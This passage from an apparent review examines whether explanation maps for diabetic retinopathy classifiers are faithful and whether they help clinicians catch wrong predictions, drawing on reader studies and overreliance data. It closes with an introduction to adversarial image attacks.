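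A heatmap that chose 15 of the 100 cells at random would score about 0.15, which means finding about two of the 15 most important cells. The worst combination found about three, and the best found seven or eight. Van Craenendonck and colleagues report in one place that every combination beat a random heatmap and in another that most did. A random heatmap is easy to beat, though, because some of the cells it chooses fall in the black corners of the picture. If the round image of the eye covers 79 of the 100 cells, a heatmap that chose at random inside the eye would score 0.19, only slightly less than the worst combination.

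The best score is slightly optimistic because Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, and the team chose the one whose maps best matched the specialists' outlines on those 54 photographs. On the other 27, the score fell only to 0.48. But the layer whose maps best match the outlines isn't necessarily the one whose maps best show what the network used.

A low score is hard to interpret because either the map or the network could be responsible. The map may have missed lesions that the network used, or the network may have used something the specialists didn't outline, such as changes in the blood vessels, as Van Craenendonck and colleagues suggest. The network can't be the only cause, since different explanation methods scored differently on the same network.

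High scores are also hard to interpret. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) says that explanation maps in DR should highlight lesions, but warns that a visually salient region is not necessarily causally important. Van Craenendonck and colleagues cite a study of everyday pictures by Hooker and colleagues, who deleted the highlighted pixels, retrained the network and found most methods no better than choosing pixels at random. They see their own results as contradicting that study, but both findings can be true, because a map can match the lesions fairly well and still fail to identify the pixels that the network needed.

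The scores also provide almost no evidence about mild DR, because only one of the 54 photographs had that grade. The best score was 0.42 for microaneurysms and 0.29 for soft exudates. One of the two worst maps gave no importance even to a large bleed.

### Why a network may skip a large haemorrhage

Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, found the same thing on the same 81 photographs. They compared 14 methods, again without LIME, on networks that only detected whether an eye had any DR. The networks relied mostly on microaneurysms, hard exudates and small haemorrhages, and made almost no use of some very large haemorrhages.

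One microaneurysm is enough to establish that an eye has DR, so a network that has found one gains little from also finding a haemorrhage. Ayhan and colleagues combined five networks of each type, and the five did not all use the same lesions. On one photograph, two networks responded to a soft exudate that the other three ignored, yet all five gave the correct answer. A clinician who rejected a prediction because the map left out an obvious lesion would often be rejecting a correct one.

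Ayhan and colleagues scored the maps by their overlap with the specialists' outlines, after enlarging the highlighted areas by whatever amount gave each method the best match. Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad scored highest, but their maps looked quite different. Guided backpropagation almost always highlighted lesions, while SmoothGrad often highlighted vessels and captured fewer lesions.

Guided backpropagation came out best, even though Adebayo and colleagues had shown that its maps hardly change when the network's weights are scrambled. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still recommend the method as a starting point for retinal images. They also ran a perturbation test, which gives some information about faithfulness. They divided each photograph into 64 patches and replaced four at a time with random noise, starting with the patches that the map ranked highest. On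 average, the networks' output fell fastest when guided backpropagation ranked the patches.

However, they also ran this test with the specialists' outlines in place of a map, and the outlines did about as well as guided backpropagation, even though the specialists had drawn them without any knowledge of the networks. So when a network relies on lesions, any picture that marks lesions can pass the test, even if it contains no information about the network. An edge detector might pass too. A retinal team that reports good deletion scores should therefore compare them with the scores of lesion outlines as well as random patches.

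The maps did add something on OCT scans of macular degeneration, a disease in which fluid leaks into and under the retina. Once noise had replaced the fluid that an ophthalmologist had outlined, continuing in that order had no more effect than hiding patches at random. Hiding patches in the maps' order kept lowering the output, and integrated gradients did significantly better than the outlines. The maps had apparently highlighted something that the networks used but the ophthalmologist hadn't marked. Ayhan and colleagues think it was the shape of the fovea, the centre of the macula. This is better evidence of the maps' faithfulness than a match with the outlines.

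None of these comparisons includes a misclassified image. Ayhan and colleagues planned to exclude such images because the maps for them could be misleading, but every network classified all 81 DR photographs correctly. Misleading maps most need study if explanations are to help clinicians decide whether to trust a label.

### Maps of right and wrong grades

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks in Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, Biswas, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared a classifier's explanations with lesions marked by ophthalmologists. They trained a MobileNet network on 35,126 photographs to assign the five grades, then explained its predictions with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Ophthalmologists had marked the lesions in 1,593 photographs. The researchers kept the brightest 10% of each Grad-CAM map and the brightest 3% of each integrated gradients map, and counted a lesion type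 as highlighted if the remaining area overlapped a marked lesion of that type by even one pixel.

They chose this lenient rule because the overlap was tiny. In one example, the area shared by the map and the haemorrhages was under 2% of their combined area, and for exudates it was about 0.5%. Grad-CAM's broad patches can't follow the outline of a small lesion.

Biswas and colleagues report separate counts for two groups of photographs. The following shares of Grad-CAM maps that touched a lesion combine both groups.

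| Reference grade | Haemorrhage, right grade | Haemorrhage, wrong grade | Microaneurysm, right grade | Microaneurysm, wrong grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (moderate) | 436 of 558 (78%) | 209 of 418 (50%) | 448 of 558 (80%) | 246 of 418 (59%) |
| 3 (severe) | 164 of 168 (98%) | 73 of 88 (83%) | 137 of 168 (82%) | 76 of 88 (86%) |
| 4 (proliferative) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |

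At grade 2, the maps touched haemorrhages much more often when the network was right than when it was wrong. The gap was smaller at grade 3 and reversed at grade 4. For microaneurysms, it was already reversed at grade 3. Integrated gradients showed a similar pattern for haemorrhages, with 84% when the network was right against 52% when it was wrong at grade 2, and 88% against 93% at grade 4.

The network graded 42% of these photographs wrongly. Across the three grades, 976 maps touched a haemorrhage, and 336 of them (34%) came with a wrong grade. A clinician who trusted the network whenever the map touched a haemorrhage would be wrong slightly less often, but would still accept more than half of the network's errors.

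Even the difference at grade 2 may be weak evidence about the maps. The counts include photographs without any haemorrhage for a map to touch. The ophthalmologists who marked the lesions also gave 640 of the 1,593 photographs a different grade from the original one, and Biswas and colleagues used the original grades. If a photograph labelled "moderate" contains only microaneurysms, a network that grades it "mild" is correct but is counted as wrong, and its map misses the haemorrhages because there are none. A fairer comparison would use only photographs that contain the lesion and have an undisputed grade.

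The counts also don't separate errors that differ in importance. If the network grades an eye with moderate retinopathy as severe, the patient still gets a referral, and the network could easily make that mistake while responding to real haemorrhages. The patient may not get a referral if the network grades the same eye as mild.

Many of the hits also occur by chance. If an eye has ten small haemorrhages scattered at random, the probability that at least one falls within a given 10% of the picture is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 30 haemorrhages, it is 96%. A map of an eye with advanced disease could therefore touch a haemorrhage almost every time without showing which parts of the picture influenced the network's prediction.

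Biswas and colleagues also examined maps of 103 IDRiD photographs by eye. The network misgraded all five photographs of mild DR, but four of the five Grad-CAM maps highlighted microaneurysms, the only lesions that define that grade. A clinician would have found those maps convincing. The network had apparently responded to the right lesions but assigned the wrong grade, an error that a map of locations can't reveal. Of the 32 photographs of moderate DR, the network misgraded 26, although 21 of the Grad-CAM maps highlighted exudates.

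The maps, especially those from integrated gradients, did highlight some suspicious spots that appeared in the same places on most of the IDRiD photographs, probably because of dust or smudges on the camera. As in the earlier example, dust can look like a haemorrhage. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the spots contributed to the network's poor accuracy on these photographs (50%, compared with 83% on its own test set), but they didn't test this by erasing them. They recognised the problem because the spots recurred across photographs, so it would be harder for a clinician with only one patient's photograph to notice.

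They also tried to automate the comparison by replacing the ophthalmologists' masks with lesions found by a second set of networks. Grad-CAM maps overlapped areas that these networks had marked as hard exudates in 20 of the 22 healthy eyes that the classifier had graded correctly. Healthy eyes have no hard exudates, so the networks had probably mistaken normal retina for lesions. Teams that audit maps automatically need to check the lesion detector first.

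### Two photographs of the same eye

Photographing the same eye twice offers a cleaner way to find errors. *Heatmap analysis for artificial intelligence explainability in diabetic retinopathy detection* (Malerbi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2024) compared 210 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one eye before and after drops widened the pupil. A classifier scored each photograph for the presence of DR, and Grad-CAM produced a heatmap to explain the score. Four of the seven researchers work for or advise Phelcom, which makes the camera.

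For 200 of the 210 eyes, the classifier gave the same answer for both photographs. For the other ten, it detected DR in only one photograph. Widening the pupil doesn't change whether an eye has DR, so one of the two answers must be wrong. These 20 photographs therefore contain exactly ten errors, each paired with a correct prediction for the same eye, which makes them almost ideal for testing whether maps reveal errors.

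A retina specialist examined the maps of these pairs. In 10 of the 20 photographs, the map highlighted at least one area that wasn't a DR lesion. Malerbi and colleagues don't say how many of those 10 photographs were misclassified. Such areas would be no guide to errors if it was five, but a very useful one if it was all 10. The specialist examined only pairs in which the answers differed or the scores were more than 0.1 apart, so it is also unclear how often maps of ordinary correct predictions highlight areas that aren't lesions.

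Malerbi and colleagues instead emphasise the statistical finding that the maps' total brightness and number of highlighted areas differed more between the two photographs when the classifier's answers differed. They conclude that this supports using heatmaps to explain the classifier. However, the finding is nearly inevitable because Grad-CAM builds its map from the same network activity that produces the score, so a large change in the score usually changes the map too. A clinician can see the disagreement by comparing the two scores, and neither the scores nor the size of the change in the map shows which photograph's score to trust.

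The specialist found only subtle differences in focus and sharpness between the photographs in these pairs, and human experts had judged them all gradable. In one pair, the score fell from 0.85 before the pupil widened to 0 afterwards, although both photographs showed microaneurysms, hard exudates and haemorrhages. Scoring a second photograph would have revealed that error without any map.

### What clinicians reward when they rate maps

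In *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues (2021) asked ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists to rate the maps that 13 explanation methods produced for OCT scans. The 60 scans included 20 from each of three diseases: diabetic swelling of the macula, new vessels under the retina, and drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The ratings ran from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully relevant"), and the team adjusted them for how generous each clinician was. The methods included SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, but not LIME.

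A method called Deep Taylor, which traces the network's output back through its layers to the pixels, came first with a median of 3.85. Guided backpropagation was second and SHAP third. Integrated gradients, a common choice for retinal images, had a median of 2.5. Occlusion scored below the other methods, even though it directly measures what happens when part of the scan disappears. (The covering square was 64 pixels wide, so its maps were coarse.)

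The clinicians said they preferred Deep Taylor because it covered more of the diseased area. They could judge this from the scan, but they had no way of knowing which parts of it the network had used, so they could only rate how plausible each explanation looked. Singh and colleagues themselves point out that guided backpropagation, the runner-up, acts as an edge detector and doesn't reveal how the model decides.

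Ratings like these can give the most useful map a low score. For example, a clinician would reasonably rate a map "not relevant" if it highlighted the camera notch described in the first section, even though that map would reveal the fault.

Clinicians also disagree about which explanations look right. The rank correlation between two clinicians' ratings was usually around 0.5, and the highest was 0.76. Two pairs had slightly negative correlations, and both included the same optometrist, who had less experience with OCT. A developer who chose an explanation method based on one clinician's ratings might therefore choose a different one based on another's.

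Clinicians liked Deep Taylor best on OCT scans, but in Ayhan and colleagues' comparison on DR photographs, it matched specialists' outlines of lesions significantly less well than guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad did. The clinicians weren't necessarily wrong, because the images and networks were different. Still, a high rating on one kind of retinal image is a poor reason to use the same method on another.

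Nearly all the maps that the clinicians rated also explained correct predictions. Singh and colleagues' network was correct on 99.3% of its test scans, so 60 scans chosen at random would contain, on average, fewer than one wrong prediction. Eleven of the 14 clinicians said they would like an explainable system to assist them in practice, but the study didn't ask them to decide whether any prediction was wrong.

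## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions

Most of the maps in the previous section explained correct predictions, and no clinician had to make a decision with them. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images, and researchers compare the decisions they make when shown only a prediction with those they make when also shown an explanation. None of the retinal reader studies described here showed clinicians a LIME map. The most detailed experiment on wrong advice used chest radiographs, and not all of its results will apply to retinal images.

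### Predictions with and without a heatmap

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) asked ten ophthalmologists, four of them retina specialists, to grade 1,796 fundus photographs from 1,612 people with diabetes. The ophthalmologists worked unaided in one condition, saw a chart of the model's scores for the five grades in another, and saw the chart plus an integrated gradients heatmap in the third.

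*Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System* (Noriega, Meizner and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with 17 ophthalmology residents at a Mexican eye hospital. Each resident judged whether each of 45 photographs showed referable DR, reading the first 15 unaided. For the other 30, the software randomly showed either its answer alone or its answer with a confidence bar and a heatmap. The heatmap came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output back through its layers and divides it among the pixels.

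Both studies had an advice-only condition. The table gives the average results for referable DR.

| Condition | Sensitivity, Sayres and colleagues | Specificity, Sayres and colleagues | Sensitivity, Noriega and colleagues | Specificity, Noriega and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% | 96.6% | 87.3% | 86.8% |
| Prediction only | 87.5% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 89.3% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% | 91.5% | 79.0% |

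The prediction alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in sensitivity. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by about one point in the first study and lowered it by about two in the second, and either change could be noise. Sayres's team concluded that, for most cases, grades plus a heatmap were only as effective as grades alone.

Heatmaps seem to have hurt accuracy most for eyes without disease. When Sayres and colleagues counted exact agreement on the five grades, heatmaps with grades improved accuracy for patients with DR (P < 0.001) but reduced it for patients without DR (P = 0.006). Specificity for referable DR barely changed, so many of the new mistakes were probably healthy eyes graded "mild", a grade that wouldn't lead to a referral.

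The harm was larger in the Mexican study, and it would have led to unnecessary referrals. With the heatmap and confidence bar, the residents made 136 readings of non-referable photographs at a specificity of 79.0%, which means about 29 false alarms. At the specificity they had with the advice alone, there would have been about 15. The software's own specificity on the hospital's patients was 90%, so it would have raised about 14 false alarms on those readings. Even if the residents accepted all 14, they must have added about 15 more by rejecting a correct "non-referable" answer.

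The design of the heatmap may explain this. It coloured the pixels that counted towards referable DR, whatever the software predicted, so a healthy eye could appear with bright patches next to the label "non-referable". A resident could easily mistake the patches for lesions that the software had given too little weight. The confidence bar may also have contributed, because some participants said it was confusing.

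With assistance, the retina specialists in Sayres's study were more accurate than the model alone, so they must have corrected more errors than they introduced. That is good evidence that experts can catch a retinal classifier's errors, but it doesn't show that the heatmap helped them.

The residents did the opposite. If the software was as accurate on their photographs as on the hospital's patients in general, they made about three more wrong overrides than correct ones in 255 readings when they saw only its answer, and about 19 more when they also saw the heatmap and confidence bar.

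Clinicians can also use the model's scores to catch errors. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a photograph that the panel of specialists graded as moderate DR. Two of the three ophthalmologists who read it unaided marked it "no DR". The model also scored "no DR" highest, but gave some weight to moderate DR. All three ophthalmologists who saw the scores but no heatmap gave the right grade. This is only one photograph, chosen by the team as an illustration, but it suggests that showing all the probabilities instead of just a label, which requires no extra computation, can prompt a clinician to look again.

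Some developers now limit when heatmaps appear. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes NaIA-RD, a screening system that turns integrated gradients into circles on the photograph, but only when it predicts DR. According to the paper, this is because heatmaps can make graders more accurate and confident but also slower. The rule keeps distracting circles off photographs of healthy eyes that the software classifies correctly. But every false alarm still gets circles, and a clinician checking a "no DR" result gets no help finding a missed lesion.

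### A network whose map is part of the calculation

All the maps so far came from a separate method applied to a finished network, so a clinician could never be sure that they were faithful. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that avoids this problem because it has to produce a map before it can make a prediction. The network, a sparse BagNet, decides whether an eye has any DR, including mild cases.

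It looks at the photograph through small overlapping windows, each 33 by 33 pixels and shifted 8 pixels from the last. On a 512-pixel photograph, a window covers about 0.8 mm of retina, or roughly half the width of the optic disc. The network scores each window separately for evidence of "DR" and of "no DR". The scores form one evidence map for each class, the average of each map becomes the score for that class, and softmax turns the two scores into probabilities. During training, the algorithm minimises

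L = CE + λ Σ |Aᶜᵢⱼ|,

where CE is the usual classification error, Aᶜᵢⱼ is the evidence for class c in the window at position (i, j), and λ sets how strongly the training penalises evidence. The penalty pushes most of the map to zero, so only a few places stand out.

Because the class score is an average, every region's contribution is known exactly. In an invented example, plain retina gives a difference of −1.5 between the "DR" and "no DR" scores, and each of two haemorrhages adds 3. The total is 4.5, which softmax converts to a 99% probability of DR. A clinician who decides that one haemorrhage is dust can subtract 3, leaving 1.5 and a probability of 82%. Subtracting both leaves −1.5 and a probability of 18%. In the three-patch example, this kind of calculation gave the wrong answer with LIME's weights. The evidence map doesn't explain why a window received its score, though, so dust that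 looks like blood would still count as evidence of disease.

The BagNet was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. On 6,956 test photographs, its sensitivity was 70.9%, compared with 76.5% for the ResNet-50, though its specificity was slightly higher (97.7% against 96.7%). Its map was much better at locating lesions. The team drew boxes around the regions with the most evidence and compared them with lesions that three ophthalmologists had marked. A marked lesion appeared in 94% of the BagNet's boxes, compared with 66% of boxes based on guided backpropagation for the ResNet-50.

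Djoumessi and colleagues then asked six ophthalmologists to classify photographs as "DR" or "no DR" under three conditions: unaided, with the network's prediction and confidence, or with the prediction, confidence and up to 12 boxes. In each condition, they read 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild DR and moderate DR. The team chose the photographs so that the network was wrong on exactly five of each 20. The table below gives the number of correct decisions, calculated from the published percentages. The last column shows how many the ophthalmologists would have got right by accepting every prediction.

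| Photographs | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and boxes | Accepting every prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (120 readings) | 68 | 101 | 98 | 90 |
| Mild DR (120) | 58 | 74 | 88 | 90 |
| Moderate DR (120) | 94 | 98 | 97 | 90 |
| All (360) | 220 | 273 | 283 | 270 |

The boxes had their largest effect on mild DR, where correct decisions rose from 74 to 88. With the prediction alone, the ophthalmologists did much worse on these eyes than if they had always accepted it, so they must have rejected many correct "DR" labels. They probably rejected fewer with the boxes because a microaneurysm is easy to miss but fairly easy to confirm once a box surrounds it. The difference between the two assisted conditions wasn't statistically significant for mild DR alone (p = 0.13).

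The table also gives a minimum for how many of the network's errors the ophthalmologists caught. The network raised false alarms on five of the 20 healthy eyes, and these eyes accounted for 30 readings. To get 101 healthy readings right, the ophthalmologists must have rejected the false alarm in at least 11 of those 30. With the boxes, the minimum is 8. The true numbers may be higher, so this doesn't show that the boxes reduced correct overrides, but there is no sign that they increased them.

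Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the boxes improved ophthalmologists' accuracy when the prediction was correct (p < 0.0001) but made no detectable difference when it was wrong (p = 0.95). The boxes therefore seem to have helped by making ophthalmologists more likely to accept correct labels, which is useful in a clinic but different from helping them catch errors.

The study was too small to establish Djoumessi and colleagues' further claim that the network's errors did not harm the ophthalmologists' decisions. Each condition included only 90 readings with wrong predictions, so a fall of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Three of the six ophthalmologists were also authors of the paper and had marked the lesions used to check the boxes.

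Decisions took an average of 11.7 seconds with boxes, 15.9 with the prediction alone and 15.2 unaided. They were also faster with boxes when the prediction was wrong (p = 0.003 against the prediction alone). Saving time is a benefit when the prediction is correct, but when it is wrong, a faster decision may mean that the clinician looked at the boxes and stopped searching. Ten of the 15 errors were missed disease, and those patients needed a longer search. Practice could account for part of the gain in speed, because the paper doesn't mention randomising the order of the three tasks.

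It is also possible that boxes make readers faster whatever they contain. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge*, a study of insulin dosing, kept the dosage advice the same in ten cases but replaced the real explanation with a shuffled one, without telling the clinicians. A retinal team could run a similar check by moving the boxes to random places. If readers were still faster, the explanation's content wouldn't be the reason.

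### How often clinicians give way

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice*, directly recorded clinicians abandoning a correct diagnosis because the software disagreed. Comparisons of average accuracy do not show these changes. In the study, 33 ophthalmologists diagnosed 154 fundus photographs covering 21 conditions, not only DR. Each first gave a diagnosis alone, then saw the output of ReVision, a model trained on retinal photographs and specialists' reports on them, and could change their answer.

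The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 58.4% to 73.2%. Of their changes, 70.4% corrected an error, 6.3% replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. In 3.5% of the cases where they kept their first diagnosis, they correctly rejected a wrong suggestion.

These percentages are shares of different totals, so 6.3% makes overreliance look rarer than it was. The rise of 14.8 points must equal the share of readings that changed, multiplied by the difference between 70.4% and 6.3%. This means about 23% of the 5,082 readings changed, or roughly 1,170. In around 74 of those, ophthalmologists abandoned a correct diagnosis. In about 137 of the roughly 3,900 unchanged readings, they kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion. If nearly all the harmful changes followed wrong suggestions, ophthalmologists who were initially right abandoned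 their diagnosis about 35% of the time when shown a wrong suggestion.

When their first diagnosis differed from the model's top suggestion, trainees changed it 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6%. Trainees' accuracy rose from 51.5% to 75.5%, so deferring helped them on average. But it would hurt them if the model began to fail on a new camera, because they were the group least likely to keep their own diagnosis.

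The opposite mistake was far more common. In about 760 readings, the ophthalmologists kept a wrong diagnosis even though the model's prediction was potentially correct.

Guo and colleagues showed ophthalmologists five possible diagnoses, five possible lesions and heatmaps together. Without an advice-only condition, the study can't establish whether the heatmaps made them more or less likely to abandon their own diagnosis for the model's. The ophthalmologists rated the heatmaps the most useful of the three (4.14 out of 5, against 4.03 for each of the others), but these ratings only measure preference. Disagreement with the model may have been more protective than the heatmaps, since the ophthalmologists' confidence fell when the model's suggestion differed from their own diagnosis.

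Language models can only simulate such experiments, but they do so cheaply. Barakat and Lotter gave GPT-4o MedGemma's actual outputs for two sets of retinal photographs. GPT-4o's area under the curve was 0.85 and 0.87 with MedGemma's yes-or-no referral, and 0.90 and 0.96 with its written description of the retina. GPT-4o did just as well with the description when it couldn't see the photograph (0.91 and 0.96), so it was apparently judging the description instead of checking it against the retina. A clinician who did the same would not catch any lesions that the description missed.

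### When the researchers control the errors

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, designed an experiment to study right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 radiographs. For each one, software suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered that it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

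Participants read 20 radiographs with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both kinds of explanation. The written explanations imitated how radiologists describe findings in reports, including location, size and certainty. The researchers told participants that each condition used a different AI model, so that an opinion formed in one condition would not affect the next. In fact, the same classifier made all the suggestions.

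Accuracy averaged over right and wrong suggestions didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. Researchers who looked only at this average would have concluded that explanations make no difference.

When the software's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They liked the written explanations best, and they thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text. The text seems to have made them trust the software too much. Some DR software may soon offer written descriptions, and this result is a reason to test them carefully before release.

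The quality of the explanation mattered too. Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct, which is different from faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations.

| Clinical content of the explanation | Suggestion wrong | Suggestion right |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | Revealing | Confusing |
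| Mostly correct | Misleading | Convincing |

When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion ("revealing" and "convincing"), heatmap and text together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, though another passage in the paper gives the gain as 4.3 points. When they didn't match ("misleading" and "confusing"), heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation.

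In the matching cases, the combined explanation beat the heatmap alone by 4.5 points and no explanation by 6.3, so the heatmap alone gained about 1.8 points over no explanation. If a heatmap gains 1.8 points when it matches and loses 4.9 when it doesn't, it has to match about 73% of the time for the gains to offset the losses. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a heatmap that matches only slightly more than half the time would do more harm than good.

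Results are similarly mixed in studies with other images and other clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but the gain from adding the map wasn't significant. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), another review, includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained advice.

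*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) limits the claim in its title to correct advice. According to Kayser's team, visual explanations in that experiment improved diagnosis by physicians who were not experts in the task. This matches the pattern with the BagNet's boxes, which helped clinicians use a correct prediction. Kayser's team also cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which maps that located lung nodules brought no improvement.

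Many other studies measure trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024) found seven such studies in medical imaging, four of which reported that explanations increased trust. More trust is good only if the prediction is right. More encouragingly, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was incorrect in two studies covered by the 2026 review of decision-making.

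### Absurd maps and convincing ones

The best argument for explanations is that they can expose reasoning that makes no clinical sense, such as reliance on the camera notch. Kayser's results support this in principle, since explanations helped when their quality matched the correctness of the advice. The radiologists tended to rate explanations of wrong suggestions much lower than those of right ones. If that held for DR, a poor map would often be a useful warning.

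The best argument against these explanations is that a map can make a wrong grade more convincing by highlighting a real lesion. Kayser's experiment found the same effect with written explanations. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the software than they were without an explanation.

The kind of error determines which of the two happens more often in DR. A map would usually reveal a shortcut like the notch, if the method can detect it. But real abnormalities probably trigger many false alarms. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that were labelled healthy but that the BagNet had confidently classified as DR. The boxes typically contained microaneurysms, exudates or similar abnormalities, which the clinicians considered too few or too slight for a diagnosis. A clinician who saw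 those boxes could reasonably agree with the network.

The network may have been right about some of those photographs and the reference label wrong, because one microaneurysm is enough for mild DR. A study that treated agreement with the network as overreliance would then count a clinician's correct decision as a mistake.

Wrong severity grades are even harder to catch, because a map shows where the evidence is but not how much of it a grade requires, as with the misgraded mild eyes in Biswas and colleagues' study. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) found a similar limit in interviews about cancer staging. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and notice local errors, but gave them too little information to judge the reasoning behind the stage. Similarly, a clinician can confirm every highlighted haemorrhage in a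 retina and still not know why the classifier chose "severe" instead of "moderate".

When a classifier misses the disease, the map usually highlights little, as in the earlier LIME example. The BagNet could in principle highlight evidence too weak for a "DR" label, and a clinician might recognise a microaneurysm there. But an unmarked photograph may reassure the clinician more than it should.

### From these experiments to DR grading

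The finding that a plausible explanation can support a wrong prediction probably applies to DR, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to lungs and the BagNet's false alarms show that retinal classifiers can also produce plausible explanations for wrong predictions. The size of the effect could be quite different, however, because Kayser's participants were not radiologists, and inexperienced readers may rely more on the software, as the trainees did with ReVision. Compared with Kayser's participants, ophthalmologists may resist a misleading map more often and screening technicians less often.

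Chest findings are also often larger than a microaneurysm. Grad-CAM in Kayser's experiment started from a 7 by 7 grid, which is fine enough to point to part of a lung but too coarse for a small retinal lesion, as is the RISE grid of the same size. Such a map would lose the main advantage of the BagNet's boxes. However, a clinician can verify a small retinal lesion by zooming in, while a doctor may remain unsure about the haziness of an early pneumonia even after a long look.

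The experiments also contained far more errors than a screening service would. The software was wrong in 30% of Kayser's cases and 25% of Djoumessi's, whereas a cleared DR product might be wrong in about 10%. Clinicians who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so the experiments may overestimate the share of errors clinicians catch in routine work, with or without a map.

There is very little evidence from user studies of LIME itself. The review of medical imaging explanations includes only one comparison involving LIME, which randomly assigned 118 participants to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images. Counterfactual images scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't experts, and those measures don't show whether anyone caught a wrong prediction.

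The benefit of the BagNet's boxes may not carry over to LIME either. It probably depended on the boxes being small and nearly always containing a lesion. In the earlier 100-patch example, three of the five patches LIME highlighted were healthy retina.

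## Adversarial images and what explanations reveal about them

Most of the wrong predictions in the previous section were ordinary mistakes, but an adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately altered to cause a mistake, usually without changing how the eye looks to a clinician. If an eye is full of haemorrhages and the classifier's output is "no DR", a clinician who reads the photograph independently will notice the conflict without an explanation map. An explanation is useful only if it adds information beyond that conflict, or if no clinician looks at the photograph.

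No study seems to have shown clinicians LIME maps of adversarially altered retinal photographs. The closest evidence comes from everyday pictures, sound recordings, mammograms and chest radiographs, and some of it may not apply to retinal images.

### A small change with a large effect

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer:

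minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ ∈ C(x).

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and f(x) is the label the classifier assigns to x. C(x) stands for any other limits, such as a rule that only one region may change. Many studies instead set a bound, ε, and accept any x′ that changes the label while keeping every colour value within ε of the original. With a bound of 1% on the usual scale of 0 to 255, each value can change by about two levels.

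Göpfert and colleagues also require that a human still give the altered photograph its original label, a condition the formula leaves out. If someone paints a convincing haemorrhage onto a photograph of a healthy retina and the classifier detects it, the classifier has labelled the picture correctly, even though the result is wrong for the patient.

An attack is "targeted" if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and "untargeted" if any wrong label will do. The difference matters in screening because changing "severe" to "proliferative" still leads to a referral, while changing it to "no DR" sends the patient home without one.

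Such small changes can work because a photograph contains so many colour values. A linear classifier multiplies each of the 786,432 values in a 512 × 512 photograph by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the coefficients are all the same size, some positive and some negative, a microaneurysm of 25 pixels that is 60 levels darker than its surroundings can move the score by at most 25 × 3 × 60 = 4,500 units, where one unit is the effect of changing one colour value by one level. Changing every value in the photograph by two levels in the direction that helps the attacker moves the score by 1,572,864 units, about 350 times as much. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 1,800 units. Real networks aren't linear, but many attacks treat them as roughly linear near the original photograph.

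Göpfert and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the whole network. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have it and uses a substitute trained on similar data, hoping that an image that fools the substitute will also fool the real classifier. Black-box results are usually the better guide to what an outsider could do to a commercial product. Either attacker also needs a way to change the photograph before the classifier receives it.

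### Attacks on retinal classifiers

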